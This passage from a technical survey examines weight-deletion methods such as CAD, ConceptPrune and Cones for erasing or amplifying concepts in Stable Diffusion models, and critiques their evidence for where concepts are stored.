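One object takes 66 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for UCE and more than an hour and a half for ESD on the same kind of graphics card. (A companion algorithm, CAD-Amplify, deletes negative components to strengthen a concept.)

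### ConceptPrune, an earlier deletion method

In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) had already erased concepts by deleting weights that they chose without using gradients. These weights were in the UNet's feed-forward layers, each of which follows a pair of attention layers and processes every region of the latent separately. The layer's first matrix produces a long list of activations, and its second matrix turns the list back into the original format. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 such layers, and ConceptPrune deletes weights from the second matrix in each.

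The method compares two sets of prompts, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat", run from the same starting noise. The score of the weight in row i and column j is its size times the overall strength of the activation that it multiplies:

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖hⱼ‖

The program deletes a weight if its score with the Van Gogh prompts is among the top 2 per cent of its row and is higher than its score with the plain prompts. Suppose a weight of 0.5 multiplies an activation with a strength of 4 for Van Gogh and 3 for the plain cat. Its scores are 2.0 and 1.5, so it meets the second condition. A weight of −0.8 with activation strengths of 2 and 2.5 scores 1.6 and 2.0, so it fails the second condition and the program keeps it. The weight's size is the same in both scores, so the second condition compares only the activations.

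Chavhan and colleagues do this at each of the first ten of 50 denoising steps and delete every weight that qualifies in at least one of those steps. This removes less than 3 per cent of the weights in the matrices concerned and about 0.12 per cent of those in the whole model.

A large score shows that a weight carries a strong signal when the concept is present. It doesn't show whether the signal helps to draw the concept, works against it or makes no difference. CAD's gradient adds that information. ConceptPrune could still remove some quite specific things without it. After Chavhan and colleagues deleted weights that responded more to "a man" than to "a woman", or the reverse, the model switched the gender of the people it drew in about 87 per cent of cases, averaged over 35 professions. Sometimes the person disappeared, which suggests that some of the deleted weights also helped to draw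 people in general.

### Results for objects

Nguyen and colleagues tested CAD on the ten ImageNette classes, deleting 0.1 per cent of the weights for each. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for the edit that targets churches and averaged over all ten edits.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Church | Other classes after the church edit | Average target | Average of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
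| Unedited | 76.2 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| CAD | 1.6 | 73.5 | 1.8 | 71.2 |
| ConceptPrune | 21.0 | 65.0 | 13.3 | 66.0 |
| ESD | 3.6 | 65.2 | 0.7 | 51.2 |
| UCE | 15.2 | 80.2 | 3.3 | 78.9 |
| RECE | 1.2 | 80.5 | 0.1 | 77.8 |

CAD erases objects about as thoroughly as methods that retrain or recalculate whole matrices. It damages the other nine classes much less than ESD does, but more than UCE and RECE, which hardly affect them. Nguyen and colleagues describe CAD as on par with UCE and RECE, but on these averages RECE is better at both erasing the target and preserving the other classes. For five of the ten objects, RECE's results are the same as UCE's because UCE had already erased those objects completely.

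ConceptPrune does badly in this comparison, but Chavhan and colleagues reported much better results on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with average accuracy of 1.8 per cent on the erased classes and 80.4 per cent on the others. The settings are a more likely explanation for this difference than the models, which are closely related. The published code has an extra threshold for how many of the early steps must flag a weight before it is deleted. The ConceptPrune paper doesn't specify its value, and Nguyen and colleagues set it to one half.

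CAD erased churches less well in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where accuracy on them fell only from 90.6 to 38.0 per cent, compared with 23.2 for UCE and 6.8 for RECE. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 79.9 to 81.6 per cent after the CAD edit, so deleting more weights might have removed more churches with little harm to those classes. When CAD erased each of the other nine objects in this version, accuracy on the erased object fell to 6.4 per cent or less. Over all ten edits, CAD also preserved the other classes better than UCE did, with an average accuracy of 78.9 per cent compared with 73.0, whereas UCE had preserved them better in version 1.4.

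### Styles, sexual content and larger models

For styles, Nguyen and colleagues used 20 prompts for each of five artists and measured the change in the pictures with LPIPS.

| Erased artist | Change in the target's pictures | Change in other artists' pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Rembrandt | 0.320 | 0.152 |
| Picasso | 0.258 | 0.127 |
| Caravaggio | 0.243 | 0.138 |
| Andy Warhol | 0.208 | 0.056 |
| Van Gogh | 0.198 | 0.089 |

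Erasing Rembrandt could affect pictures in the style of Caravaggio, and vice versa. Both painted dark scenes with strong light, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some weights serve more than one concept. Erasing these two artists had the largest side effects in the table. But the Rembrandt edit was also the strongest, and relative to the change in its target's pictures, it disturbed other artists' pictures slightly less than the Picasso edit did. Each side effect is also an average over four other artists, so it doesn't show how much of the damage fell on the one with the similar style. Shared weights are a reasonable explanation, but similar text vectors for the two names could have the same effect.

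Deleting 0.075 per cent of the weights to erase sexual content reduced detections on the I2P prompts from 798 to 43, the fewest of the methods compared. ConceptPrune left 62 and RECE left 98. The CLIP score on ordinary captions barely changed, falling from 31.32 to 31.30.

The results in other models varied more:

| Model | Detections before | Detections after CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 761 | 277 |
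| SD-XL | 748 | 95 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 514 | 157 |

In version 2.1, RECE left only 18 detections, but it lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions by more than two points, whereas CAD barely changed it. In the two larger models, Nguyen and colleagues deleted at most 0.03 per cent of the weights. The score on ordinary captions did not change for SD-XL, but it fell from 32.08 to 30.63 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer. The method therefore works on a very different architecture, but there it makes images match ordinary captions less well.

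### Deleting from different kinds of layers

Nguyen and colleagues also ran CAD separately on four kinds of layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the average accuracy over the ten objects.

| Layers with deletions | Target class (%) | Other classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.8 | 71.2 |
| Self-attention | 5.3 | 58.0 |
| Cross-attention | 25.4 | 42.3 |
| Residual | 19.0 | 20.9 |

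The first row matches CAD's main results for every class, so those results came from deleting weights only in the feed-forward layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that weights in the other layer types are highly entangled, because deleting one concept's positive components there also damages other concepts.

The cross-attention result shows how much such a comparison depends on the type of edit. Deleting cross-attention weights left the target in a quarter of the pictures and ruined many others. UCE also changes only cross-attention, but it left the target in 3.3 per cent of the pictures and did no visible harm to the other classes. UCE can protect a list of other words, whereas a deleted weight is missing for every prompt. The bad result therefore shows that deletion is a poor way to edit these layers, and gives little information about which concepts they hold.

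The self-attention result is harder to reconcile with the idea that feed-forward layers hold the concept. Deletions in self-attention left churches in 0.8 per cent of the pictures and no tench, while deletions in the feed-forward layers left churches in 1.6 per cent. The feed-forward edits did less damage to other concepts, which makes those layers the better place to delete weights. But edits to entirely separate weights can erase the same object, as with ESD-u and UCE.

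### Few weights in many layers

Deleting 0.1 per cent of the weights was enough to erase most objects, as Nguyen and colleagues' localization hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis also predicts that other concepts will be unaffected, which is only roughly true, since the other classes lost seven percentage points on average. They acknowledge that some of the deleted weights may serve several concepts. When they deleted more weights, most of the damage to other classes came after the target had almost disappeared, which they take as a sign that concepts are largely separate.

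None of this shows that the important weights are close together. CAD limits the deletions in each row of every matrix it edits, which spreads them across all the feed-forward layers whatever the scores are. For example, if two layers each have ten rows of 1,000 weights and the limit is 0.1 per cent, CAD can delete at most one weight per row, or ten per layer. Even if the 20 highest scores are all in the first layer, it can delete only ten of those weights, along with up to ten less important ones in the second. The even spread therefore comes from the method, and the deletions can't reveal whether the important weights are concentrated in one layer.

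In the restoration tests, the layers that could bring back a concept were scattered across the UNet. CAD's result doesn't contradict this, because those tests counted layers, while CAD counts weights inside layers. Both results follow if drawing a church depends on a few weights in each of many layers. The concept is then "localized" in that it depends on few weights, even though those weights are "distributed" across the UNet.

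CAD could test whether a concept is concentrated in particular layers without much extra work. It could rank all the weights together, with no limit per row, and count how many of the top scores fall in each layer. It could also delete weights in one layer at a time and check whether any single layer is enough to erase the concept.

### What to compare the deletions with

Nguyen and colleagues don't report how well a model generates images after losing the same number of random weights, or the same number of its largest weights. Their closest test was 1,000 random deletions, but they used these to check the estimate of J and didn't measure the effect on the images.

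Random deletion would be a weak baseline, because large networks usually tolerate the loss of one random weight in a thousand. Deleting the largest weights, with the same limit per row, would be a stronger one. The attribution score is a weight times its gradient, so it tends to be higher for large weights, and some of those may matter for every picture. ConceptPrune is a partial comparison because it selects weights partly by size, but it can delete up to 2 per cent of a row at a single step, and many more weights in total than CAD.

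The ten object edits act as controls for one another. The edits for parachutes and churches, for example, follow the same procedure with the same limit on deletions. The parachute edit reduced accuracy on parachutes from 96.2 to 2.0 per cent, but accuracy on the other nine classes, including churches, fell only from 76.2 to 68.9 per cent. This is good evidence that the scores pick out weights that matter more for the target than for other objects. But deleting weights that only carry the word's influence, rather than store the concept, would give the same result.

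Another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows why specific erasure isn't enough to show where a concept is stored. They multiplied the negative components and left the positive ones unchanged. By the same linear estimate, doubling a weight has the opposite effect to deleting it, so doubling the negative components should weaken the concept.

| Edit | Target class (%) | Other classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
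| Positive components deleted | 1.6 | 70.4 |
| Negative components × 1.5 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| Negative components × 2 | 3.5 | 70.6 |
| Negative components × 3 | 0.2 | 35.8 |

Doubling the negative components worked almost as well as deleting the positive ones. A weight's score can't be both positive and negative, so the two edits should have no weights in common. If successful erasure showed where a concept is stored, the same church would be stored in two separate sets of weights, one of which is supposed to suppress it. Nguyen and colleagues note that doubling the negative components may leave the knowledge in the positive ones.

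The jump between the second and third rows also casts doubt on the straight-line estimate, which predicts that multiplying by 1.5 has half the effect of doubling. Multiplying by 1.5 didn't lower accuracy at all. The estimate may be poor for changes of this size, or J may have fallen steadily until the classifier suddenly stopped recognizing the object in the pictures.

### A small edit can come from the method

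The number of weights that a successful edit changes depends on the criterion used to choose it. Novello and Tonello (2026) show this in *Empty SPACE* by modifying UCE's calculation. UCE keeps the new matrices as close as possible to the old ones, which spreads tiny changes over all their weights. *Empty SPACE* adds a penalty on the total size of the weights, λ · Σ|w|, which favours solutions in which many weights are zero.

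Their method, SPACE, alternates between adjusting the matrix to improve the erasure and moving every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.1, a weight of 0.35 becomes 0.25, and a weight of −0.04 becomes 0. In SD-XL, this sets 80 to 90 per cent of the key and value weights in cross-attention to zero, and the remaining weights change more than they would with UCE.

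When Novello and Tonello tried to erase Van Gogh's style from SD-XL, UCE reduced his CLIP score only from 33.81 to 33.56, while SPACE reduced it to 30.00. They attribute UCE's weakness to the model's size, since SD-XL has 340 million key and value weights and Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 19 million. But SPACE was not selective, because it lowered Picasso's score even more, from 34.06 to 27.85.

UCE and SPACE start from the same erasure goal and the same matrices, but UCE changes nearly every weight slightly, while SPACE leaves only a small minority of the weights in use. Neither pattern measures how many weights the original model used for Van Gogh, because each follows from a term the designers added to the calculation. CAD does score the weights of the original model, but its designers also set the number of deletions in advance. Its results show that deleting 0.1 per cent of the weights is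 enough to disrupt a concept, though many more may take part in drawing it.

### Would another prompt lead to the same weights?

If a concept depends on a particular small set of weights, different ways of triggering it should lead to the same set. Researchers have tested this on memorised images, training pictures that a model reproduces almost exactly when given the right caption.

*Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) reports evidence for localization. Different groups of captions for memorised images led to highly similar sets of weights, and deleting these weights reduced the copying. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding DoRI*, reached the opposite conclusion by studying one image at a time. They found 100 text vectors that each made Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce the same training picture, and recorded which weights two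 existing methods, Wanda and NeMo, would delete for each vector. Wanda uses the same weight-times-activation score as ConceptPrune in the feed-forward layers, while NeMo selects unusually active units in the value layers of cross-attention.

Agreement between two sets of weights is the number they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two sets of ten weights with five in common score 5/15, or 0.33. Wanda's agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was about 0.6 in the first layer, where it found most of its weights, and above 0.8 in the others. The higher scores overstate NeMo's agreement, because it found no weights in three of the seven layers examined and Kowalczuk and colleagues count two empty sets as perfect agreement.

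Two sets of equal size must share three quarters of their weights to reach an agreement of 0.6, so that figure is not especially low. But vectors for the same image agreed only about as much as captions for different images did. The methods therefore seem to find weights involved in reproducing memorised images in general, rather than those specific to one image. This would also explain why different groups of captions led to similar weights in the 2024 experiments.

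Kowalczuk and colleagues stress that a single memorised picture is a different target from a broad concept, and their constructed text vectors may also affect the network differently from ordinary prompts. But the same comparison would suit CAD. One could score the weights separately for "church", "chapel" and "a building with a steeple and a cross", then check whether the top weights overlap more with one another than with those for "parachute". If they did, we would have much better reason to say that the weights belong to the concept and not just to the word in the prompt.

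## Strengthening an object by deleting single weights

Nguyen and colleagues also used deletion to make Stable Diffusion better at drawing particular objects, although deleting parts of a network usually makes it worse at something. Their second algorithm, CAD-Amplify, deletes negative components, which are weights whose removal should strengthen a concept. After one such edit, the model drew a recognisable chain saw in 98.2 per cent of attempts, up from 69.0. They conclude that diffusion models contain weights that suppress concepts the models have learned. An older method complicates that conclusion, because it used almost the same calculation to make a model draw subjects the model had never seen.

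### Scoring weights on five photographs

CAD-Erase scores weights by how far the target's name moves the noise prediction. CAD-Amplify works from photographs of the object instead. Nguyen and colleagues take five from ImageNette, mix noise into them and have the model predict that noise from a prompt for the object. The objective is the ordinary training loss on these photographs with a minus sign in front:

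J = −E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, c, t)‖²

J rises towards zero as the predictions improve. Each weight's score is again its value times the gradient of J, and the program zeroes the weights with the lowest scores.

Suppose the loss is 0.20, so J is −0.20. A weight of 0.8 has a loss gradient of 0.05, so its gradient for J is −0.05 and its score is −0.04. By the straight-line estimate, deleting this weight should reduce the loss to 0.16. A second weight of −0.4 has a loss gradient of 0.10 and a score of +0.04. Deleting it should raise the loss to 0.24, so the program keeps it.

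This objective doesn't protect other concepts, so the program could delete a weight that makes chain saws harder to generate even if the model needs that weight to generate golf balls.

### Large gains, except for the object that needed them most

The last column of the table gives the share of the original failures that disappeared.

| Stable Diffusion version | Object | Before (%) | After (%) | Failures removed (%) |
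|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Cassette player | 7.2 | 27.6 | 22 |
| 1.4 | Chain saw | 69.0 | 98.2 | 94 |
| 1.4 | Church | 76.2 | 93.8 | 74 |
| 1.4 | Gas pump | 79.0 | 94.6 | 74 |
| 1.4 | Tench | 80.4 | 93.4 | 66 |
| 2.1 | Cassette player | 15.6 | 18.6 | 4 |
| 2.1 | Parachute | 63.2 | 96.4 | 90 |

In version 1.4, the unedited model drew these five ImageNette classes least reliably. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell by 0.4 to 4 points, so the edited models didn't draw the target for every prompt.

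The cassette player is the only one of these objects that the unedited model usually fails to draw, and it improved least after the edit. In version 2.1, the edited model drew about 15 more recognisable cassette players in 500 pictures, which could be chance. Nguyen and colleagues amplified only two objects in that version, although tench (76.6 per cent) and garbage trucks (84.0 per cent) also had room for improvement.

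They also tried to strengthen nudity by deleting the 0.1 per cent of weights with the most negative scores for "naked". Detections on the I2P prompts rose from 798 to 991 in version 1.4, but armpits and bellies account for 105 of the 193 extra detections. In version 2.1, detections rose only from 761 to 786, and in a copy of version 1.4 from which ESD had erased nudity, they rose from 88 to 102. These last two changes are too small to mean much. For SD-XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the paper reports only erasure, so the evidence for amplification comes entirely from older UNet models.

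### Cones: a new subject from deleted weights

In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) had already made Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw something by setting weights to zero. Their aim was personalization, for example teaching the model to draw a user's own cat from a few photographs. The usual approach, DreamBooth, retrains the whole network until a rare word stands for the cat. Cones only sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

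For one subject, Cones deletes about 1.3 per cent of the weights in the attention layers. Liu and colleagues used CLIP to compare the resulting pictures with the user's photographs and with the prompts. By these measures, Cones worked about as well as DreamBooth, which retrains all the weights. Cones scored 0.725 for similarity to the photographs and 0.361 for agreement with the prompt, while DreamBooth scored 0.731 and 0.344.

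Two sets of deletions can also go into the same model. After Liu and colleagues deleted the weights for a particular cat and for a particular wooden pot, the model could draw both in one picture. However, *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that found that training with this approach took a lot of resources and that success rates fell as the number of subjects grew.

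Liu and colleagues call the deleted weights "concept neurons" and describe them as responsible for generating the subject. Nguyen and colleagues call weights of this kind "negative components", which suggests the opposite role.

### The same score with the sign reversed

The two methods choose weights by the same first-order rule, as the following steps show.

1. Both start from photographs of what the model should draw, and both measure a squared error L. Cones compares the predicted clean picture with the real one, while CAD-Amplify compares the predicted noise with the real noise. Because the noisy latent is a fixed mixture of the two, one error is a multiple of the other at each step: ‖ẑ₀ − z₀‖² = ((1 − αₜ)/αₜ) · ‖ε̂ − ε‖². Only the relative importance of the denoising steps can differ.
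2. Multiply one weight θ by a number a between 0 and 1. To first order, the loss becomes L(aθ) ≈ L(θ) − (1 − a) · θ · ∂L/∂θ.
3. Since 1 − a is positive, the loss falls when θ · ∂L/∂θ > 0. This is Cones's criterion for a concept neuron.
4. CAD-Amplify sets J = −L, so its score is θ · ∂J/∂θ = −θ · ∂L/∂θ.
5. This score is negative exactly when Cones's criterion holds, and the lowest CAD scores belong to the weights with the highest values of θ · ∂L/∂θ.

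In the earlier example, the weight of 0.8 has θ · ∂L/∂θ = 0.04, so it is a concept neuron in Cones and a negative component in CAD. The weight of −0.4 is neither.

Cones and CAD-Amplify differ more in their complete methods than in their criteria for choosing weights. Cones adds a second term to L that measures the error on pictures of other members of the category, such as other cats, so that the edit doesn't turn every cat into the user's cat. It considers only the key and value matrices of the attention layers. It deletes every weight whose score passes a threshold, whereas CAD-Amplify deletes a fixed number of weights.

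Cones also recalculates its scores many times. Liu and colleagues give every weight a multiplier ξ that starts at 1 and adjust the multipliers by gradient descent for 1,000 steps. They then set to zero the weights whose multipliers have fallen far enough. At the first step, the gradient for each multiplier is θ · ∂L/∂θ. At later steps, it also reflects the changes to the other weights, which CAD's single pass can't take into account. The two methods would therefore choose different weights even from the same photographs and layers.

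### Whether CAD was first to find negative components

Nguyen and colleagues say they are the first to show that negative components exist and how to locate them systematically. They distinguish Cones, which is meant to insert new objects, from CAD-Amplify, which magnifies knowledge the model already has. They also mention an earlier method that amplifies facts in language models by strengthening positive neurons.

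The difference in purpose affects what the experiments can show, because a chain saw has a success rate before the edit and an unknown cat doesn't. But by CAD's definition, every weight that meets Cones's criterion is a negative component for the loss that Cones uses. Liu and colleagues had therefore located such weights in a diffusion model in 2023, though they named and interpreted them differently.

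Researchers had also found components with negative effects in other kinds of networks. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied "negative heads" in the language model GPT-2 Small and cited earlier reports of them. They also warned that attribution methods can miss negative components if they search only for parts that help with a task.

The closest precedent is *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024), by Shah, Ilyas and Madry, on which CAD builds. Their editing method ranks components once, then deletes those with the most negative scores to strengthen a behaviour or those with the most positive scores to weaken it. Deleting 3 components from an image classifier corrected its label for a photograph from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen". Deleting 8 of the 22,720 components lowered the classifier's accuracy on chain-link fences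 from 66 to 20 per cent.

That method also scores each component on reference examples and looks for components that matter more for the target than for the reference examples. CAD-Amplify does not make this comparison. The 2024 paper tested CAD's formula, gradient times weight, as a baseline. When 5 per cent of an ImageNet classifier's components were deleted, the predictions of the paper's own method had a correlation of 0.65 with the real effects, compared with 0.34 for the best baseline.

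More narrowly, CAD appears to be the first work to both delete such weights from a diffusion model to strengthen objects it could already draw and count how often this succeeded.

### Deletion can add information

Cones also weakens the inference that if deleting weights strengthens a concept, those weights had been suppressing it. Deleting weights made Stable Diffusion draw the user's cat, which was presumably not in its training data, so the model had learned nothing about that cat that the weights could suppress.

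This happens because the choice of which weights to delete carries information. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) give an extreme example in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*. They took small networks with random weights and kept only the weights that, in a trained copy of the network, had become large without changing sign. They set the rest to zero. The untrained networks then classified 80 per cent of a set of handwritten digits correctly, where guessing would get about 10 per cent. Replacing the remaining weights with constants of the same sign raised accuracy to 86 per cent.

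The list of deletions carried knowledge of digits from the trained copy into the random network, which had no suppressed knowledge of them. Zhou and colleagues describe masking as a form of training. In Cones, the list for a single subject takes up 1.43 megabytes, which is enough to hold a lot of information about a subject such as a cat.

CAD-Amplify may work in the same way, as a crude training step on five photographs, with deletion as the only way to change a weight. A useful control would be to retrain the model briefly on the same photographs, stopping when the loss on them has fallen as much as it does after the deletions. If that raised the success rate for chain saws equally, the deletions would be no better evidence of suppression than any other training that lowers the loss.

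### More knowledge or more typical pictures

A higher score may also mean that the pictures have become easier to classify. A ResNet-50 both selected the five photographs and scored the results. The selection is probably a minor problem, because such a classifier recognises most ImageNette photographs and no gradient from it enters the edit. A bigger problem is that the photographs come from ImageNet, which also defines the classifier's categories. An edit that makes generated chain saws look more like ImageNet's should therefore raise the score even if the original pictures were already good.

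Nguyen and colleagues show pairs of pictures made from the same starting noise before and after the edit, choosing cases in which the classifier had rejected the first picture. They describe the edit as adding details of the concept. This fits the idea that the model had stored those details but left them out of its pictures. But the classifier could also reject a building that a viewer would already call a church, then accept it once the edit added a steeple.

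This is more likely for some objects than for others, because ImageNet has separate categories for monasteries and bell towers, and for cassettes and tape players. If the classifier had labelled many of the original cassette players as tape players, the rise to 27.6 per cent could partly reflect a change of label for much the same machine. Comparing the classifier's wrong answers before and after the edit would show how often this happened.

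Accuracy on the other nine classes fell slightly, so the edit's effect was at least partly specific to the target. This doesn't fit a simple version of the explanation, in which the edit made every picture look more like an ImageNet photograph. Accuracy on the other classes should then have risen too.

### Erasure and amplification don't share a ranking

Nguyen and colleagues rank the weights for "church" in two separate lists, rather than in one list running from the weights that draw churches to those that suppress them. CAD-Erase ranks weights by their effect on the gap between the prompted and unprompted predictions, and CAD-Amplify ranks them by their effect on the prediction error.

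The two can give the same weight opposite signs. Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the unprompted prediction is 0.20, the prediction for "church" is 0.30 and the true noise is 0.25. Suppose also that deleting a certain weight raises the prediction for "church" to 0.40 and doesn't change the unprompted one.

| | Before deletion | After deletion | Sign of the weight's score |
|---|---|---|---|
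| Erasure objective (squared gap) | 0.01 | 0.04 | Negative |
| Amplification objective (minus squared error) | −0.0025 | −0.0225 | Positive |

The weight weakened the effect of the word "church" according to the erasure objective, but helped the model draw churches correctly according to the amplification objective. If the true noise were 0.50, both scores would be negative, because deleting the weight would bring the prediction closer to the true noise.

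The success of either CAD-Erase or CAD-Amplify therefore doesn't confirm the scores that the other uses. The missing experiment is to delete the weights with the highest amplification scores and see whether the object disappears. The outcome isn't obvious, because the training loss had worked less well for erasure in earlier research.

### Doubling the negative components

In the doubling test described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the negative components of the ten target objects, which cut average accuracy on those objects to 3.5 per cent. French horns still appeared in 11.4 per cent of pictures, the highest rate of the ten, and tench appeared in none.

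The suppression hypothesis predicts this result, which covers more objects than the amplification test does. But doubling a weight is a large change that can do harm whatever the weight's role was. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that a concept depends more on the direction of a neuron's weight vector than on its length. In a small demonstration, halving all the weights in the cross-attention matrices hardly affected pictures of a cat, while rotating each neuron's weight vector independently badly damaged the images. Doubling only selected weights also changes the direction. For example, doubling the second number in (3, 4) gives (3, 8), which turns the vector by about 16 degrees.

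Doubling the positive components as a control could settle whether the sign of the score matters here. By the straight-line estimate, this should make the object more common. If it also made the object disappear, the results would show only that the concept is sensitive to large changes in these weights. Nguyen and colleagues report results for doubling negative components and deleting positive ones, but not for this control. They also don't say which of their two objectives they used to rank the weights for this test. If they used the erasure objective, the doubled weights are not the ones that CAD-Amplify deletes.

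Multiplying by 1.5 had no effect on average and changed no single object's accuracy by more than one point. There may be a threshold between 1.5 and 2, or an error in the code may have left the model unchanged at 1.5. Testing a few intermediate values would distinguish the two. Multiplying by 3 did the most damage in the edit for chain saws, where accuracy on the other nine classes fell to 6.7 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the right multiplier is hard to choose.

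### What a negative component could be

The simplest reading is that a negative component's function is to suppress a concept. Language models do have such components. For example, GPT-2 Small has an attention head that lowers the probability of words the model is about to repeat. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and this head reduces that prediction, which leaves more probability for "war".

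McDougall and colleagues established this by working out what the head responds to and what it does. For about 96 per cent of the vocabulary, the head's weights give the most attention to the word that the model is currently predicting. For about 85 per cent, the attended word is among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. When they removed everything from the head's behaviour except these two functions, 76.9 per cent of its effect remained. They also showed that the head reduces the model's overall loss, although they don't know why training produces such heads. There is no comparable account of when the negative components for chain saws act, what they change in the image or whether the model benefits from them.

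A second possibility is that the weight serves a rival concept. Training pushes each weight towards a value at which small changes no longer reduce the average loss. A weight that makes chain saws worse can therefore remain if it makes other things even slightly better. Suppose one training picture in a thousand shows a chain saw, and the weight's average score on these pictures is −0.04. An average score of about +0.00004 on all the other pictures would balance it.

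*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* reports a similar case. A classifier trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, was right 96 per cent of the time overall but only 47 per cent of the time for the group it did worst on. Deleting 26 components raised that group's accuracy to 85 per cent and reduced overall accuracy by 5 per cent, so the components had been hurting accuracy for a minority while helping with most other pictures.

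Damage to rival concepts would be easy to miss in the tests of CAD-Amplify. A church's likely rivals are castles and mosques, and a cassette player's are radios and tape players. None of these is among the ten ImageNette classes, so the small losses on the other nine classes don't show how much the edit damaged the concepts most at risk.

The third reading is that the scores are noise, reflecting accidents of the five photographs. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) explains that after enough training, the average of this kind of score tends to zero, and its typical size then depends on how much it varies. If a million weights had no consistent effect on chain saws and their scores varied randomly around zero, the lowest 0.1 per cent would still be a thousand weights with scores about three standard deviations or more below zero. Averaging over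 more photographs would shrink all the scores, but there would still be a lowest thousand.

Noise can't explain all the deleted weights, because the edits improved hundreds of new pictures that were not used in the scoring. It could still account for most of them, with a minority producing the gains. Cones reports that, in one layer, the weights deleted for the cat and for the wooden pot had only 2.42 per cent in common. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that subjects are well separated, but the deletions would also overlap very little if the scores fit the details of particular photographs. They don't report how much the deletions overlap for two sets of photographs of the same cat.

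A list can also contain weights that would be selected for any prompt. Liao and colleagues chose cross-attention weights by their size and the strength of their input, and found that about 53 per cent of the selection stayed the same whatever the prompt. They therefore ran 20 varied prompts and removed from the selection the weights chosen for all 20. Their score ignores whether a weight's effect is positive or negative, so CAD's lists may overlap less. But the same check would be easy to run on the negative components of the five objects.

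### Experiments that would separate the readings

The three readings predict different results in experiments that need no new methods.

| Experiment | Suppressor | Weight serving a rival | Noise from the photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the weights again with five other photographs | Mostly the same weights | Mostly the same weights | Mostly different weights |
| Delete them, then prompt for similar objects | Little damage | Clear damage to particular objects | No consistent pattern |
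| Record when the weights have most effect | When a chain saw is forming | When the rival is forming | No consistent pattern |

The first experiment should be run before the others, because interpreting the weights is of little use if they depend on which photographs are used. It could also use the model's own successful pictures instead of a second set of photographs. If these led to different weights, the original list would reflect the look of ImageNet photographs more than it reflects chain saws.

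For the second, the similar objects should be the ones the classifier mistook failed chain saws for before the edit. If it labeled many of them power drills, power drills are the concept to test. The third is the hardest, because a single weight's effect is too small to follow through fifty denoising steps. Researchers would have to group the deleted weights by unit, measure each group's output while the model draws chain saws and other tools, and check whether that output moves the picture away from a chain saw.

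## Methods that can turn a concept up or down

Deleting a weight is all-or-nothing, but other methods let researchers adjust the strength of an edit and see how the concept fades or grows in the images. Some of these methods change the weights, and others change the activations while the model generates an image.

### Reversing the sign in ESD

ESD trains the model towards a noise prediction on the far side of the unprompted one. Changing one sign in its goal should turn the eraser into an amplifier:

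g = ε̂_old(zₜ, ∅, t) + η · [ε̂_old(zₜ, c, t) − ε̂_old(zₜ, ∅, t)]

Suppose that for one number in the latent the unprompted prediction is 0.2 and the prediction for "cassette player" is 0.5.

| Strength η | Goal for erasure | Goal with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.7 | 1.1 |

At strength 1, the reversed goal is 0.5, which the original model already predicts, so training would change nothing. A lower strength would weaken the concept, and a higher one would amplify it. At strength η, erasure moves the prediction by (1 + η) times the gap between the two original predictions, while the reversed version moves it by (η − 1) times that gap. A reversed edit therefore needs a strength of 3 to move the prediction as far as erasure does at strength 1.

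The reversed goal is the formula for classifier-free guidance, with η as the guidance scale. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the effect of guidance on the probability of each picture x:

P_new(x | c) ∝ P_old(x | c) · [P_old(x | c) / P_old(x)]^(η − 1)

With η = 2, if the prompt makes one picture eight times as likely and another twice as likely, the first gains four times as much as the second. Unmistakable cassette players replace some of the less typical ones, so this kind of amplification usually reduces variety.

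Guidance during generation then multiplies the effect of the edit. If training reaches the goal of 0.8 and does not change the unprompted prediction, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.6 = 4.7. The original model gives the same value at a scale of 15, so when the prompt contains only the object's name, a user could get the same result by doubling the guidance scale. The edit might be more useful in longer prompts, because a higher guidance scale strengthens every word and the edit might strengthen only one.

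Networks can learn goals of this form. *Target-Driven Distillation* (2024) covers models that learn to produce guided predictions directly. Their training goal is the reversed ESD goal with a strength above 1, applied to all prompts. *Efficient Distillation of Classifier-Free Guidance using Adapters* (2025) puts guidance into small sets of added weights.

LECO, an open-source relative of ESD, has a setting to either "erase" or "enhance" a single concept. Its documentation on Mintlify includes an example that enhances the word "detailed" with a strength of 2, but no measurements. The example also trains "detailed" on the model's predictions for a stronger phrase, "highly detailed, intricate details", so some of the effect could come from that phrase. By default, LECO uses a strength of 1 and trains the target on the model's predictions for the target itself. With these defaults, the "enhance"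 setting would leave the model unchanged.

No published experiment seems to measure how well reversed ESD amplifies a concept in an intact model. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) instead used a reversed goal to restore concepts that had already been erased from models.

Reversed ESD would also depend on how well the gap between the two predictions represents the concept. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) measured this gap for "nudity" in versions of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and found that distillation, which trains a model to generate images in fewer steps, degrades the gap's direction. An amplifier that pushes along this direction could therefore work less well in distilled models.

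### Concept Sliders
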